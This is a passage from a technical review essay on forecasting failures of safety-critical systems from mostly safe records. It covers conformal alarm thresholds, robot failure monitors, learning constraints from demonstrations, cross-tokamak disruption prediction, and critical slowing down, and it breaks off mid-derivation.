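Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, forecast crashes from simulated near misses at five junctions in Leeds, England. One driver model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, and another followed simple rules. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, then either fitted each run separately and averaged the forecasts or pooled the runs before fitting. The table compares the trained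 model's forecasts with police records from 2021 to 2023.

| Junction | Observed | 95% range | Separate fits | Pooled fit | Simulated crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| D | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

*Crashes per year at four of the five junctions.*

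Forecasts from the separate fits fell within the 95% range at all five junctions, and those from the pooled fits did at three. The rule-based model produced no usable forecast because four of its fits were invalid and the fifth predicted no crashes. Liu and colleagues note, however, that such models have done better after calibration to the specific junction.

The ranges are so wide that having all five forecasts fall within them is only limited evidence for the method. A forecast of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have been within all five, although choosing that number would have required crash records, which the tail method did not use. The forecasts also depended heavily on the fitting procedure. At junction B, pooling the same simulated runs changed the forecast from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At junction C, the pooled fit had a shape parameter of −0.33 and its tail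 ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so it implied that crashes were impossible there, although the police had recorded two in three years.

Crash estimates depend on the analyst's choices. In a study of three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, Yue and colleagues' estimates were better when they estimated the threshold within the model than when they chose it from plots. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that performance varied with the measure of a near miss, and that using two measures together, with a threshold that changes with conditions, worked best overall. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting using artificial intelligence-based video* notes relatively large prediction errors in an earlier study of freeway lane changes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) covers far more road,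 with real-time risk estimates from self-driving cars' sensor data on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The last column of the Leeds table comes from counting the crashes that the learned drivers had in simulation. At junction D this gave 47,304 crashes a year, when the true figure was under three. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the scarcity of crashes in the training data, which contained many near misses. Extrapolating from the near misses worked much better, but this method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. Most near misses involve drivers who reacted in time. A driver who has fallen asleep may crash without reacting, and near misses among alert drivers are little help in estimating how often that happens.

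## The case for flagging unfamiliar states with conformal thresholds

An operator may not need to know where failure begins if an alarm goes off whenever the system leaves the conditions in which it has always been safe. At T2, an alarm set just above 380°F, the highest temperature in the test batches, would have gone off before the violent reaction started. The owners could have set it without knowing that the reaction existed.

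An alarm for unfamiliar states needs a score for how unusual the current state is and a threshold for that score. When the only measurement is a temperature, the reading can be the score. A robot's cameras produce thousands of numbers at every moment, so engineers use a one-class detector, a model trained only on normal examples, to reduce them to a single score.

### Ways to score unfamiliarity

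Some scores estimate density, meaning how common a state is in the safe records. Density is hard to compute for images, so FAIL-Detect, the system in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, uses a shortcut called logpZO. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise centered on zero. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

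Other scores use reconstruction error. A network learns to compress normal observations and rebuild them, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Random network distillation is similar. Engineers give one network random weights that never change, then train a second network to copy its outputs on normal observations. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs and usually poor elsewhere, so the difference between the two networks' outputs is the score.

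Distance scores are simpler. One method, PCA-kmeans, summarizes the training observations as 64 typical points and measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest of these.

A monitor can also score the robot's plans. Many robots plan several steps ahead and replan before finishing those steps, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC, a score from the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measures how much the plans differ where they overlap.

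None of these scores measures danger. A new object on the table can raise them even if the robot would have succeeded, and a failure that looks like normal operation raises none of them.

### A threshold from ranks

Suppose an engineer has 19 clean runs that the detector did not train on. The engineer records the highest score in each run and sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 peaks. If a new clean run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 20 runs is equally likely, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth. The peak exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 20.

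The same argument works for any number of clean runs, *n*. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below *α*, the engineer sorts the peaks from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new clean run causes an alarm only if its peak ranks above position *k* among all *n* + 1 runs. That has probability (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is at most *α*. This is a conformal threshold.

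With 19 runs, no finite threshold guarantees a rate below 1 in 20. If the engineer asks for 1 in 100, the formula gives *k* = 20, but there are only 19 peaks. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so the alarm never goes off. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a finite threshold takes at least 9,999 clean runs.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of clean runs the engineer might have collected. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the true false-alarm rate around that average. With 19 independent runs, the true rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 peaks fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution of peaks, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

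### Missed failures need failure examples

The rank argument holds for any score, even a useless one. If the score were a random number, the threshold from 19 clean runs would still give a false alarm in 1 of 20 clean runs, but it would catch only 1 in 20 failures. How many failures an alarm catches depends on how failing runs score, and the clean runs contain no information about that.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply the rank argument to unsafe examples instead. A simulator predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and a score rates how safe the prediction looks. The system warns unless the new case looks safer than nearly all the known unsafe ones. If the new case is in fact unsafe and exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so the system rarely mistakes it for a safe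 one. With *M* unsafe examples, the probability of a missed failure is at most

*ε* + 1/(*M* + 1)

where *ε* is a setting the engineer chooses. Limiting missed failures to 5% therefore takes at least 20 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough to keep false alarms low too.

They also prove that with a smaller number *M* of unsafe examples, any rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a missed-failure rate of at most *ε* must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (*M* + 1)*ε* of safe cases. For a 5% guarantee, that means false alarms in at least half of safe cases with nine unsafe examples, and at least 95% with none.

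In tests on recorded driving in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the rate of missed failures stayed within the set limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. For a robot picking up objects, a 5% limit on missed failures gave a false alarm rate of 11%, and a 10% limit gave 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping score with random numbers, missed failures still stayed within the limit, but the system raised alarms in 90 to 95% of safe cases.

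The driving study counted a situation as unsafe when another road user came within a set distance, so it did not need examples of crashes. Many organizations could collect such data. But the limit applies to close approaches, not to crashes, and covers only new unsafe cases that resemble the old ones. For example, thirty cases of cars braking suddenly would not support a guarantee about cars running red lights.

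### Thresholds beyond the highest clean score

An operator who monitors thousands of runs a day may need a false-alarm rate far below 1/(*n* + 1). Pasche and colleagues get a finite threshold by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, the tail formula from extreme value theory, to the highest calibration scores. If a share *p* of the scores exceeds a high level *u*, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of *α* is

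*λ* = *u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) · [(*p*/*α*)^*ξ* − 1]

where *σ* is the scale and *ξ* the shape parameter.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 clean runs exceed *u*, the scale is 1, and the engineer wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The threshold is then 3.6 above *u* for a shape of −0.2, 6.2 for a shape of 0, and 12.3 for a shape of 0.2. Fifty runs are too few to tell these shapes apart. A failing run that peaks at 8 above *u* would set off the alarm under the first two shapes but not the third.

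To allow for this uncertainty, Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the best estimate. In their simulations, the best estimate was often too low when calibration data were scarce, while the upper end usually met the target but was sometimes much higher than necessary. The method assumes that the fitted tail continues past the data, and it gives up the exact guarantee that ranks provide. They consider this unavoidable, since nobody can bound such extreme values from a finite sample without further assumptions.

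The method was tested on daily forecasts of the flow of the Aare river in Bern, with ten years of data for calibration and 38 years for testing. The goal was an upper limit that the next day's flow would exceed only once in 10,000 days, or about 1.4 times in the test period. Ordinary conformal limits were infinite at that level. The extended limits were finite and met the target with every forecasting model tested.

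Setting a failure alarm's threshold at the upper end of the interval interrupts the operator with fewer false alarms, but it is less safe because more failures pass unnoticed. Erring on the high side is safe for flood estimates because people then prepare for more water than comes.

### When clean runs are not exchangeable

Engineers should calibrate the threshold on the peak score from each run rather than treat each moment as a separate case, because scores from neighboring moments are usually similar. Calibrating on individual moments would also set the false alarm rate per moment instead of per run. If 5% of moments in clean runs exceeded the threshold, and a run had 50 independent moments, 92% of clean runs would contain a false alarm.

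A single threshold can be too lenient early in a task if scores normally rise later. FAIL-Detect therefore lets the threshold vary over time. It computes the average score at each moment from some of the clean runs, then measures the largest amount by which each remaining run's score exceeds that average. This still gives one number per run, so the rank argument applies.

Whole runs can also be correlated. Luo and colleagues note that situations from the same drive resemble one another, so a system may miss several in a row even if its average miss rate is as promised. They argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. In their driving tests, the missed-failure rate varied little between random splits of the data, but they had sampled only one trajectory from each scene, which removes much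 of the correlation that would matter to a fleet owner.

An average can also hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms in 1% of dry runs and 21% of rainy ones. If it rains on a fifth of days, the overall rate is 5%, but staff might reasonably stop trusting the monitor in the rain.

Gradual change breaks the guarantee. In the reactor with mineral scale in its cooling jacket, a score equal to the cooling capacity lost so far would rise with every batch. A threshold set from the first 19 batches would then trigger an alarm in every later batch, including the many that are still safe.

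One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the present one. Pasche and colleagues did this for the Aare, a river whose flow is higher in late spring and summer, by giving the most weight to days from the same part of the year. This works for conditions that recur, but Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because the river's behavior had changed too much.

### Robots that learn from successes only

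Robots that learn by imitation are a natural test case because they train on successful demonstrations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. It compared seven scores with two existing methods, PCA-kmeans and STAC. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so a monitor that never raises an alarm gets 50%.

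Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but these figures use whichever score did best in each case. An engineer with only successful runs could not have known which score to choose. The logpZO score was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons. It also took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which generates 256 plans. STAC's alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished.

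Thresholds calibrated under the original conditions did not always work when conditions changed. In simulation, they still worked after a bump moved the camera by 10 cm. On the real robots, starting with a crumpled towel or using one of a new color sometimes led to alarms in nearly every successful run. The researchers suggest that some of these successes were so slow and jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but the robot must first operate there unmonitored to collect them. Calibration data were also scarce. For the crumpled towel, only 13 runs determined the width of the new threshold band. Ranks from 13 runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 14, and the target was 1 in 20.

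*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, a monitor designed to avoid alarms about harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the robot's actions are also uncertain. It measures uncertainty by sampling many plans and checking how widely they scatter. Uncertainty is fairly low when the plans split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and higher when they spread all over the space.

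Requiring both signs cannot cause more false alarms than either sign alone, but it can cause more missed failures. A robot may confidently do the wrong thing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* treats this as a separate kind of failure and uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The table shows averages over all five tasks. A "per-moment" threshold treats each moment separately and has no guarantee for the whole run, whereas the "constant" and "band" thresholds have one if the runs are exchangeable. Alarm times are given as fractions of the maximum run length.

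| Monitor | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PCA-kmeans | Per-moment | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| logpZO | Constant | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| STAC | Constant | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| FIPER | Per-moment | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| FIPER | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |

In its main result, FIPER detected 92% of failures using the threshold that has no guarantee, and about a third of successful runs caused a false alarm. With the band, FIPER still detected many more failures than logpZO at the same false-alarm rate, but its alarms came later. With a constant threshold, FIPER lost most of its advantage in detection.

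Even the guaranteed thresholds led to false alarms in 13 to 16% of successful runs, above the targets of 1 to 10%. This is probably partly because most test runs, unlike the calibration runs, took place under changed conditions, such as different block sizes. The real tasks also had only ten calibration runs each, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11.

Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and how many recent moments to combine by comparing results on the test runs, including those that failed. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fairly even. But someone without failure data could not tune a monitor this way and should expect worse results.

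A newer system, FoMo-FD, got much better results on surgical tasks. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on successful demonstrations to predict what a camera will show four steps later, given recent images and the robot's commands. The score measures how improbable the actual image is under that prediction. It can reveal a failure in which every image looks normal but the movement between images does not.

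The tests of FoMo-FD covered picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back tissue and inserting a tube with a real surgical robot and synthetic tissue. For each task, the threshold was the highest peak from 19 successful runs, as in the example above. With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. At the same false-alarm rate, logpZO detected 61.9%. A vision-language model given descriptions of the possible failures detected 17.8% and raised more false alarms.

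Some of this success may not carry over to an operating room. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open or adding simulated blood to the image. The system detected 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. Retraining with four random seeds gave averages of 93.4% detection and 4.7% false alarms, slightly worse than the main model. Huang and colleagues also report 96.9% detection, but they got that figure by adjusting the thresholds after the test to allow 5% false alarms in each task, which nobody could do in advance.

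FoMo-FD also detects failures more than it predicts them. An alarm counted as a detection only if the score was above the threshold at or after the start of the failure, and the alarm came 0.98 seconds late on average. Whether that is soon enough to stop the robot depends on the failure. It may be if the robot has dropped a needle, but not if it has cut an artery.

The choice of camera also made a large difference. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures and had no false alarms. For both cameras, the threshold came from 19 clean runs and had the same 1-in-20 guarantee. On the clean runs alone, the fixed camera would have seemed at least as good. Huang and colleagues needed the 320 failures to discover its low detection rate.

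## The case that information about failure must come from elsewhere

People who must not let a system fail can still learn about its failures from sources other than its own safe/failed labels. They can study what skilled operators avoid, cause failures in a simulator or on a test bench, use failure data from similar machines, or draw on what others have written about the danger. Each source relies on an assumption in place of the missing examples: that the operators had good reasons for what they avoided, that the simulator fails the way the real system does, that similar machines fail alike, or that somebody foresaw the problem.

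### What a detour reveals

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows how to get unsafe examples out of safe ones. Suppose we know how a system moves and what its operator is trying to minimize, such as distance. If the operator takes a longer path than the known constraints require, every shorter path that satisfies them must break a constraint we don't know about. One safe run therefore yields a set of unsafe examples without anyone having to carry them out.

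For example, an operator might drive a robot across a three-by-three floor of tiles, from the middle-left tile to the middle-right one. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and the operator wants the shortest safe path. Going straight across takes two moves, but the operator goes around the top, which takes four. The only shorter path runs through the center tile, so that tile must be unsafe. The bottom row remains unknown, because going around the bottom would also have taken four moves. On a floor four tiles wide, the straight path crosses two middle tiles, so the same detour shows only that at least one of them is unsafe. If the operator later drives straight down through one of them, the other must be the unsafe one.

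In a five-by-five example from Chou and colleagues, each of the 25 tiles could be safe or unsafe, which gives about 33.6 million possible unsafe regions. Four safe trips reduce these to 256 if we learn only that the tiles they crossed are safe. If we also assume that the shorter paths were unsafe, three remain, and no further trip could distinguish them.

The method finds the edge of a failure region but not its interior. To show that a state is unsafe, we need a path shorter than the one the operator took, on which every other state is known to be safe, so the unsafe state must lie within one step of a safe one. Knowing the edge is enough for an operator who only wants to stay out of the region. However, the method may also miss some of the edge. No path is shorter than a straight line, so an operator who drives straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall.

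Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, infer more by also assuming the shape of the failure region. If the region is a single box with sides parallel to the axes, two unsafe corners imply that everything between them is unsafe, including states far from any demonstration. But if there are two boxes with a gap between them, the same reasoning wrongly labels the gap unsafe.

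### Barriers around what experts have done

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, don't need to know what the operator is minimizing. They learn a barrier function *h*(*x*), which is positive in states that the controller may use and negative just outside them. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

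where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. If *α*(*h*) = *h*, for example, *h* may fall by at most 10 per second when it equals 10, by at most 1 per second when it equals 1, and not at all when it reaches zero. The system can approach the edge but never cross it.

Training such a function requires negative examples, and safe demonstrations contain none. Robey and colleagues create them by drawing a small ball around every demonstrated state, wrapping a thin layer around all the balls together, and requiring *h* to be negative throughout the layer. The negative label is a convention, since nobody has checked whether the layer is dangerous. They can prove that the system will stay within the demonstrated region, given the equations of motion, dense enough data and limits on how sharply the functions vary. But *h* reaches zero at the edge of what the experts did, which may be far from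 the failure boundary.

The equations also have to remain true. A barrier learned from normal batches at the Louisville plant would have relied on equations for a vessel with a working vent, which no longer applied once the valve stuck.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the detour argument to decide which states to label unsafe. The method starts with a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety, such as one that steers a car straight toward its goal. A simulator runs this controller with a safety filter that is still learning, and a classifier learns to distinguish the states it visits from those the experts visited. States that only the simulated car visits are labeled unsafe. The filter then learns to avoid them, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal case, this identifies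 both the obstacle and the states from which a collision has become unavoidable, such as heading for a wall too fast to turn.

On four simulated systems, the resulting filters outperformed two earlier methods, one that treats the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe and one that treats the results of unusual actions as unsafe. They did about as well as filters trained with the true safety labels. The test suited the method, though, because its experts were programs that departed from the reference controller only when a correct barrier function intervened for safety.

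### Cautious operators and ignorant ones

People may avoid a faster option for reasons other than safety. Suppose hotter batches at the Louisville plant would have finished sooner. If we assumed the operators were minimizing time, we would conclude from the six comparison batches that going above 300°F was unsafe. But the operators may have stayed at or below 300°F to get the right color, or because the recipe required it.

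Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the learned unsafe region will be too large if the expert departs from the reference controller while still safe. An overcautious expert also shrinks the region that Robey's barrier allows. Both errors put the boundary in the wrong place, though they waste capacity and don't usually endanger anyone.

One remedy is to allow for some inefficiency. If the operator's path has cost *c*, and the operator never exceeds the best possible cost by more than a fraction *δ*, then only paths with cost below *c*/(1 + *δ*) must be unsafe. On the nine-tile floor, the conclusion about the center tile holds if the operator's paths are less than twice as long as necessary. When detours are smaller, even a modest *δ* can make it impossible to infer that any path is unsafe.

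Chou and colleagues tried a softer version on people in a driving simulator. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the driver's own as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a path was unsafe fell linearly to zero. The estimated unsafe region was less accurate than in their other experiments. The 90% threshold was also an assumption, and if a driver habitually took routes 20% longer than necessary, the method would treat safe shortcuts as certainly unsafe.

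Operators' ignorance is more dangerous than their caution, because their choices can reveal only the hazards they know about. The operators in the AIChE accident evidently saw no danger in resuming the feed at 25°C, so an analysis of their earlier choices probably would not have revealed that danger.

### Failures made in a simulator

We can simulate as many failures as we need. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built an alarm for a maneuver in which a test pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Because the new aircraft's exact characteristics are unknown, they drew random values from a plausible range and simulated flights until they had 50 unsafe ones.

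The alarm uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then checks whether that prediction lies closer to the states that preceded simulated failures or to those from safe flights. As in Luo and colleagues' work, ranking the unsafe cases gives a threshold that limits missed failures, here to as little as 1 in 51.

In tests on 500 more simulated flights, repeated with ten different training sets, the rate of missed failures stayed within the chosen limit. These flights came from the same range of characteristics as the training flights, so the result confirms the arithmetic but not the simulator's realism. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if we can treat it as another random draw from that range. Simulating 5,000 failures would allow a much tighter limit, but only for aircraft like the simulated ones. Small differences can matter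 a lot, as in NASA's first model of the F-15 test wing, where minor changes in mass greatly changed the predicted flutter speed.

A simpler alarm that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the 0.5 g limit did at least as well in the same tests. When engineers can measure the margin and know the limit, they may not need failure examples to choose a good score. Feldman and colleagues designed their alarm for cases where nobody can state the safety rule so simply.

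In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) produced robot arm failures in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the arm's workspace that takes about 20 minutes to build from 100 photographs. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, rotated them by up to 30° and added noise to the robot's actions. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed.

Their monitor first computes a momentary safety score *h* from three things: whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the training views, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A network then learns to predict the lowest score that the rest of the run will reach:

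*Q*(now) = min{*h*(now), *γ* · *Q*(next)}

where *γ* is a discount factor. If *Q* is negative, the monitor expects the run to go wrong even if everything looks fine at the moment, and it adjusts the robot's action in the direction that raises *Q*.

On the real robot, the success rate rose from 20–25% to 100% on two tasks, each run 50 times. Fifty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, and that limit applies only to disturbances like the ones tested. The predictions became unreliable when objects moved further than in the simulated runs. The twin reproduced the scene's appearance more accurately than the objects' behavior on contact, and it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

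The simulated failures seem to have given the monitor information that uncertainty alone could not. Ahmed and Begum also trained five copies of the robot's controller and used the disagreement among the copies as an alarm score. This score had an AUROC of 0.525, where 0.5 is chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. Monitors trained on failed runs scored above 0.98.

Staging failures on real equipment avoids a simulator's errors, but the people who stage them may choose failures that are easy to detect. In Huang and colleagues' surgical tests, the monitor detected a larger share of staged failures than of natural ones.

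### Borrowed failures: fusion machines

A tokamak confines a very hot gas called a plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. In a disruption, confinement suddenly collapses, and the released heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. Existing tokamaks have survived thousands of disruptions. ITER, the much larger machine under construction in France, has to keep them below 1% of full-power runs, according to Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*. ITER's operators therefore need a good disruption alarm before they have many disruptions to train it on.

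Using other machines' failures requires assuming that the mechanism of disruption is the same in all tokamaks, an assumption stated explicitly in *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023). Zhu, Rea and colleagues tested how far this holds for three machines in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (2020): EAST in China, and DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod in the United States. They treated each in turn as the new machine and measured how well a neural network could identify disruptions 50 milliseconds ahead.

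| New machine | Only the other two machines' data | Plus 10 disruptions and 10 safe runs of its own | All its own data, no others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EAST | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.973 |
| DIII-D | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| C-Mod | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.801 |

*AUROC for predicting disruptions.*

Training only on other machines' data gave much worse predictions than training on a machine's own data. Zhu and colleagues then varied the failures, called disruptions, separately from the safe runs. Adding other machines' disruptions improved predictions for a new machine, while adding their safe runs made predictions worse. This held whichever machine they treated as new, and even when the training data already included plenty of disruptions from that machine.

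The proposed explanation is that normal operation depends on a machine's size, walls and instruments, while several signals, such as the voltage around the ring, rise on different machines as a disruption approaches. The best training set for EAST that used few of its own disruptions therefore combined about 6,000 of its safe runs, 20 of its disruptions and 1,424 disruptions from the other two machines. The model trained on this set scored 0.959, close to the 0.973 achieved with all of EAST's own data, which included 2,301 disruptions.

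A large safe-only record can be very valuable once failure examples are available from another source. The 10-and-10 mixture in the table scored 0.837 for EAST, and the better recipe used only ten more EAST disruptions, so most of the improvement probably came from adding EAST's safe runs and leaving out those from other machines.

Other researchers also report good results from little local data. In *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022), a model trained on J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak, needed only 20 EAST runs to perform about as well as one trained on 1,896. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) starts with a detector from existing machines and replays 350 EAST runs in chronological order, as if EAST had just been switched on.

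Liu and colleagues trained on data from EAST to predict disruptions on a new machine, J-TEXT, without using any experimental data from J-TEXT. They made up for some of the missing data by simulating J-TEXT's plasma. A second program converted the simulated temperatures, densities and magnetic fields into the signals that J-TEXT's instruments would have recorded. Because each simulation takes a lot of computation, the researchers took readings at 12 positions around the ring in each one and used them as 12 examples.

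The simulation raised the rate of accurate early warnings from 50% to 57% across 1,596 real J-TEXT runs, which is still far from what ITER needs. All the simulated disruptions began with impurities entering the plasma, so they offered little help with disruptions that start in other ways.

### Dangers that people have written about

Written warnings about ladders could help a robot that has never encountered a person on one. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that gets its failure information from foundation models, which are large models trained on a wide range of text and images. The foundation model receives a description of the robot's surroundings and lists possible failures, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature."

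FORTRESS then has to recognize these dangers quickly. A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between a description *e* of the robot's surroundings and a danger *d* is

1 − (*e* · *d*) / (|*e*| |*d*|)

FORTRESS treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all the descriptions in the safe records are. The safe records set the threshold for closeness, and the foundation model determines which dangers to compare against. In one example, a ladder is acceptable but a person standing on it is not.

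The table compares the balanced accuracy of FORTRESS with three embedding models. The boat and vehicle tests used synthetic descriptions, and the third test used data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction.

| Method | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten named dangers, Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Ten named dangers, Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Ten named dangers, OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
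| Only the word "Safe," best of the three | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Asking a language model each time, best of three | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The named dangers matter, because accuracy fell almost to chance when Ganai and colleagues replaced them with the single word "Safe." With the best embedding model, FORTRESS also beat the much slower method of asking a language model about each scene. But Voyage AI's model was the best for the boat and far from the best for the real robot. Someone with only safe records could not have known which model to choose, and the wrong choice would have lowered accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

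Naming a danger helps only if someone can also observe it. "Vent valve stuck shut" would be an obvious entry on a list of dangers for a pressure vessel, but without a reading of the valve's position, the Louisville plant's descriptions of a normal batch and the fatal one would have looked the same until the pressure rose.

### How much a few real failures add

Failures are most useful if what we learn from them applies to new situations. *SAFE* (2025) tests this on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. SAFE is a small network that takes the model's internal activity as input and outputs a failure score. It learns from successful and failed runs of some tasks, then monitors tasks outside its training data. Training requires a label for whether each run failed, but not for when the failure occurred.

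The table gives the average AUROC over four combinations of robot model and simulated test. The existing detectors that model familiar data normally learn only from successes, but here the researchers also gave most of them the failed runs.

| Detector | Learned from failures | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SAFE, simpler version | Yes | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, version with memory | Yes | 0.823 | 0.770 |
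| Distance to nearest past runs | Yes | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO, adapted | Yes | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Variation among sampled actions | No | 0.713 | 0.708 |

On familiar tasks, the listed detectors that had learned from failures led the one that had not by 8 to 11 points. On new tasks, the adapted logpZO lost nearly all of that lead, while SAFE kept about 7 points of it. SAFE's advantage came mainly from two of the four combinations. In the other two, the best detectors on new tasks checked the consistency of the robot's actions and used no failure examples. I take this as moderate evidence that failure examples help with new tasks, and stronger evidence that they help with the tasks they came from.

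A robot can also fail at a new task in a familiar way. Robots miss their grip or drop things in many tasks, and *SAFE* shows that the internal activity of one robot model looks similar when it fails at different tasks. A detector that has learned to recognize missed grasps of a pot may well recognize missed grasps of a cup.

Unfamiliar kinds of failure are harder to predict. C-Mod had molybdenum walls, and many of its disruptions were fast collapses that began when some of this metal entered the plasma. DIII-D has carbon walls, and most of its disruptions involve a magnetic disturbance that stops rotating. A network trained on DIII-D and EAST scored 0.588 on C-Mod, not much better than chance. Unfamiliarity explains only part of this, since a network trained on all of C-Mod's own data still reached only 0.801. About 40% of the recorded sequences leading up to C-Mod's disruptions looked like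 normal operation, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these would be hard for any data-driven predictor using the same signals.

ITER will probably add new causes of failure. Liu and colleagues mention heating by alpha particles, which the fusion reactions produce, and new patterns in how impurities build up. Records from today's machines have no examples of these, so until ITER runs, examples will have to come from simulation.

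## Whether a coming collapse shows in safe-regime dynamics

Whether a forecaster needs examples of failure depends partly on whether the system behaves differently as failure approaches. The cliff reactor shows no sign of trouble below 300°F, but many systems do show signs beforehand, because whatever keeps them in their normal state weakens before it fails. Researchers look for such signs by measuring how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, or by training a model on the system's motion at several safe settings and then running the model at an untested one.

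### Critical slowing down

Suppose that a quantity *x* is pulled back toward an equilibrium *μ* in proportion to its distance from it, while random disturbances push it around:

d*x* = −*α*(*x* − *μ*) d*t* + *σ* d*B*

Here *α* is the recovery rate, *σ* is the strength of the disturbances, and d*B* is a random push that averages zero. After a single push of size *d*, the remaining displacement at time *t* is *d* · e^(−*αt*), so a smaller *α* means a slower recovery.

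The variance *v* of *x* follows from a balance. The pull toward equilibrium reduces the variance at a rate of 2*αv*, and the disturbances add *σ*² per unit of time. These cancel when

*v* = *σ*² / (2*α*)

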